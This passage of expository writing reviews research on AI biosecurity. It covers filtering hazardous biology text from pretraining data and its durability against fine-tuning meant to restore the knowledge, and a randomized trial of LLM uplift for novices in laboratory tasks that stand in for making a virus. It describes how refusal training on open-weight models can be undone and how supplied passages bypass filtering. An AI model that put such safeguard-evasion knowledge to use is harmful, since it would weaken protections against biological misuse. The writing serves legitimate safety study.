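Developers can also try to make a model safer by changing its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could have harmful uses. They focused mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. If a developer only trains such a model to refuse dangerous requests, other people can undo that training with little compute.

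The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A less strict filter for the final stage sent suspicious documents to a small language model, which decided whether to remove them, and removed only 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

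O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions that are harmless themselves but require knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

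If data is measured in tokens, a product of the factors would have predicted no change, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. (The filtered models read some of the remaining text twice.) If data is measured in distinct documents, the product would have predicted a loss of about 8%. The actual loss was much larger on the filtered subject and close to zero on others, because specialised facts come from a small share of documents. For this hazard, the content of the documents therefore matters far more than their number.

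The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. It mostly lasted through further training on about 300 million tokens of text chosen to restore the knowledge, while safeguards that developers add after training failed with less than a tenth as much. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do this much training could probably do more. They think collecting good enough text would be harder. The question set and its related documents cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much capability a given amount of effort on collecting text would restore.

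Filtering didn't stop the models from using information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Supplied information can therefore substitute for information from training, at least when the task is to find an answer in a text. A safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics reduced the models' ability to use the passage, but no combination of defences that the researchers tested withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

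How much this weakens the protection depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model probably adds little. This is reasonable for a user who can understand what they find, but a novice might still benefit from a model that explains a difficult document, and multiple-choice questions don't measure that. Developers who control access to their models could even benefit from the substitution by giving trusted researchers a database of sensitive information and withholding it from everyone else.

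The results may not extend to other kinds of hazard. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from particular documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. They also tested only one size of model, which hadn't had the usual training to follow instructions. A larger model might be better at working out the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

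### Novices in the laboratory

If a dangerous project needs both information and practical skill, better information from a model may add little for someone without the skill, because the model can't do physical tasks such as pipetting for them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied how much uplift language models give beginners in real laboratory work. Uplift is the increase in a person's success due to AI.

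The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked with harmless materials and without human guidance on five tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

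Four people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were much too high, but their ratio of 2.25 is inside the confidence interval.

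Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues chose to run an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

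The trial contradicts one prediction of a simple product. If AI assistance were a factor that could fall to zero, nobody without it would have succeeded, but five people did. Risk models such as SaferAI's avoid this problem by starting from a baseline without AI and multiplying it by the uplift, so having no AI means multiplying by 1.

Whether uplift multiplies across tasks is harder to tell. Suppose AI raised success in the cell task by a quarter, as observed, and had no effect on the chance of completing the other two tasks. If the chances multiply, overall completion would rise from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one extra person in a group of 77. If one of the other tasks were the limiting factor, overall completion might not rise. The trial was far too small to tell these cases apart. Multiplying the typical gain of 1.4 over three tasks would predict nearly a threefold rise for the whole sequence,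 whereas the pooled analysis estimates a rise of about 1.3-fold. We would expect this difference if the same people tend to succeed at every task, but the interval around the smaller estimate is wide, from 0.69 to 2.35.

A shortage of practical skill could explain why models that do very well on biology tests helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand. But some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on skills people learn by watching others, yet beginners did better at it than expected, and AI seemed to help most with that task. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which are errors of information that better models could correct.

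The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better in the cell task. Biology tests may exaggerate how useful a model is to a beginner, because experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

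Hong and colleagues tested for interactions in the cell task and found no clear evidence that the benefit of AI depended on a person's reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of language models. This is only weak evidence that no such interactions exist, because the trial was small and nearly all the participants were beginners. A better test of the practical-skill explanation would use four groups, one for each combination of AI access and hands-on training. If skill is the limiting factor, AI should help trained people more than untrained people.

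The trial also covers only the models available in mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only after almost three-quarters of the sessions, so most of the work relied on older systems. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. A more accurate model could sharply raise completion of the DNA task if wrong information was the main obstacle. If the obstacle was practical skill, it might have little effect until someone trained the users or automated the laboratory work.
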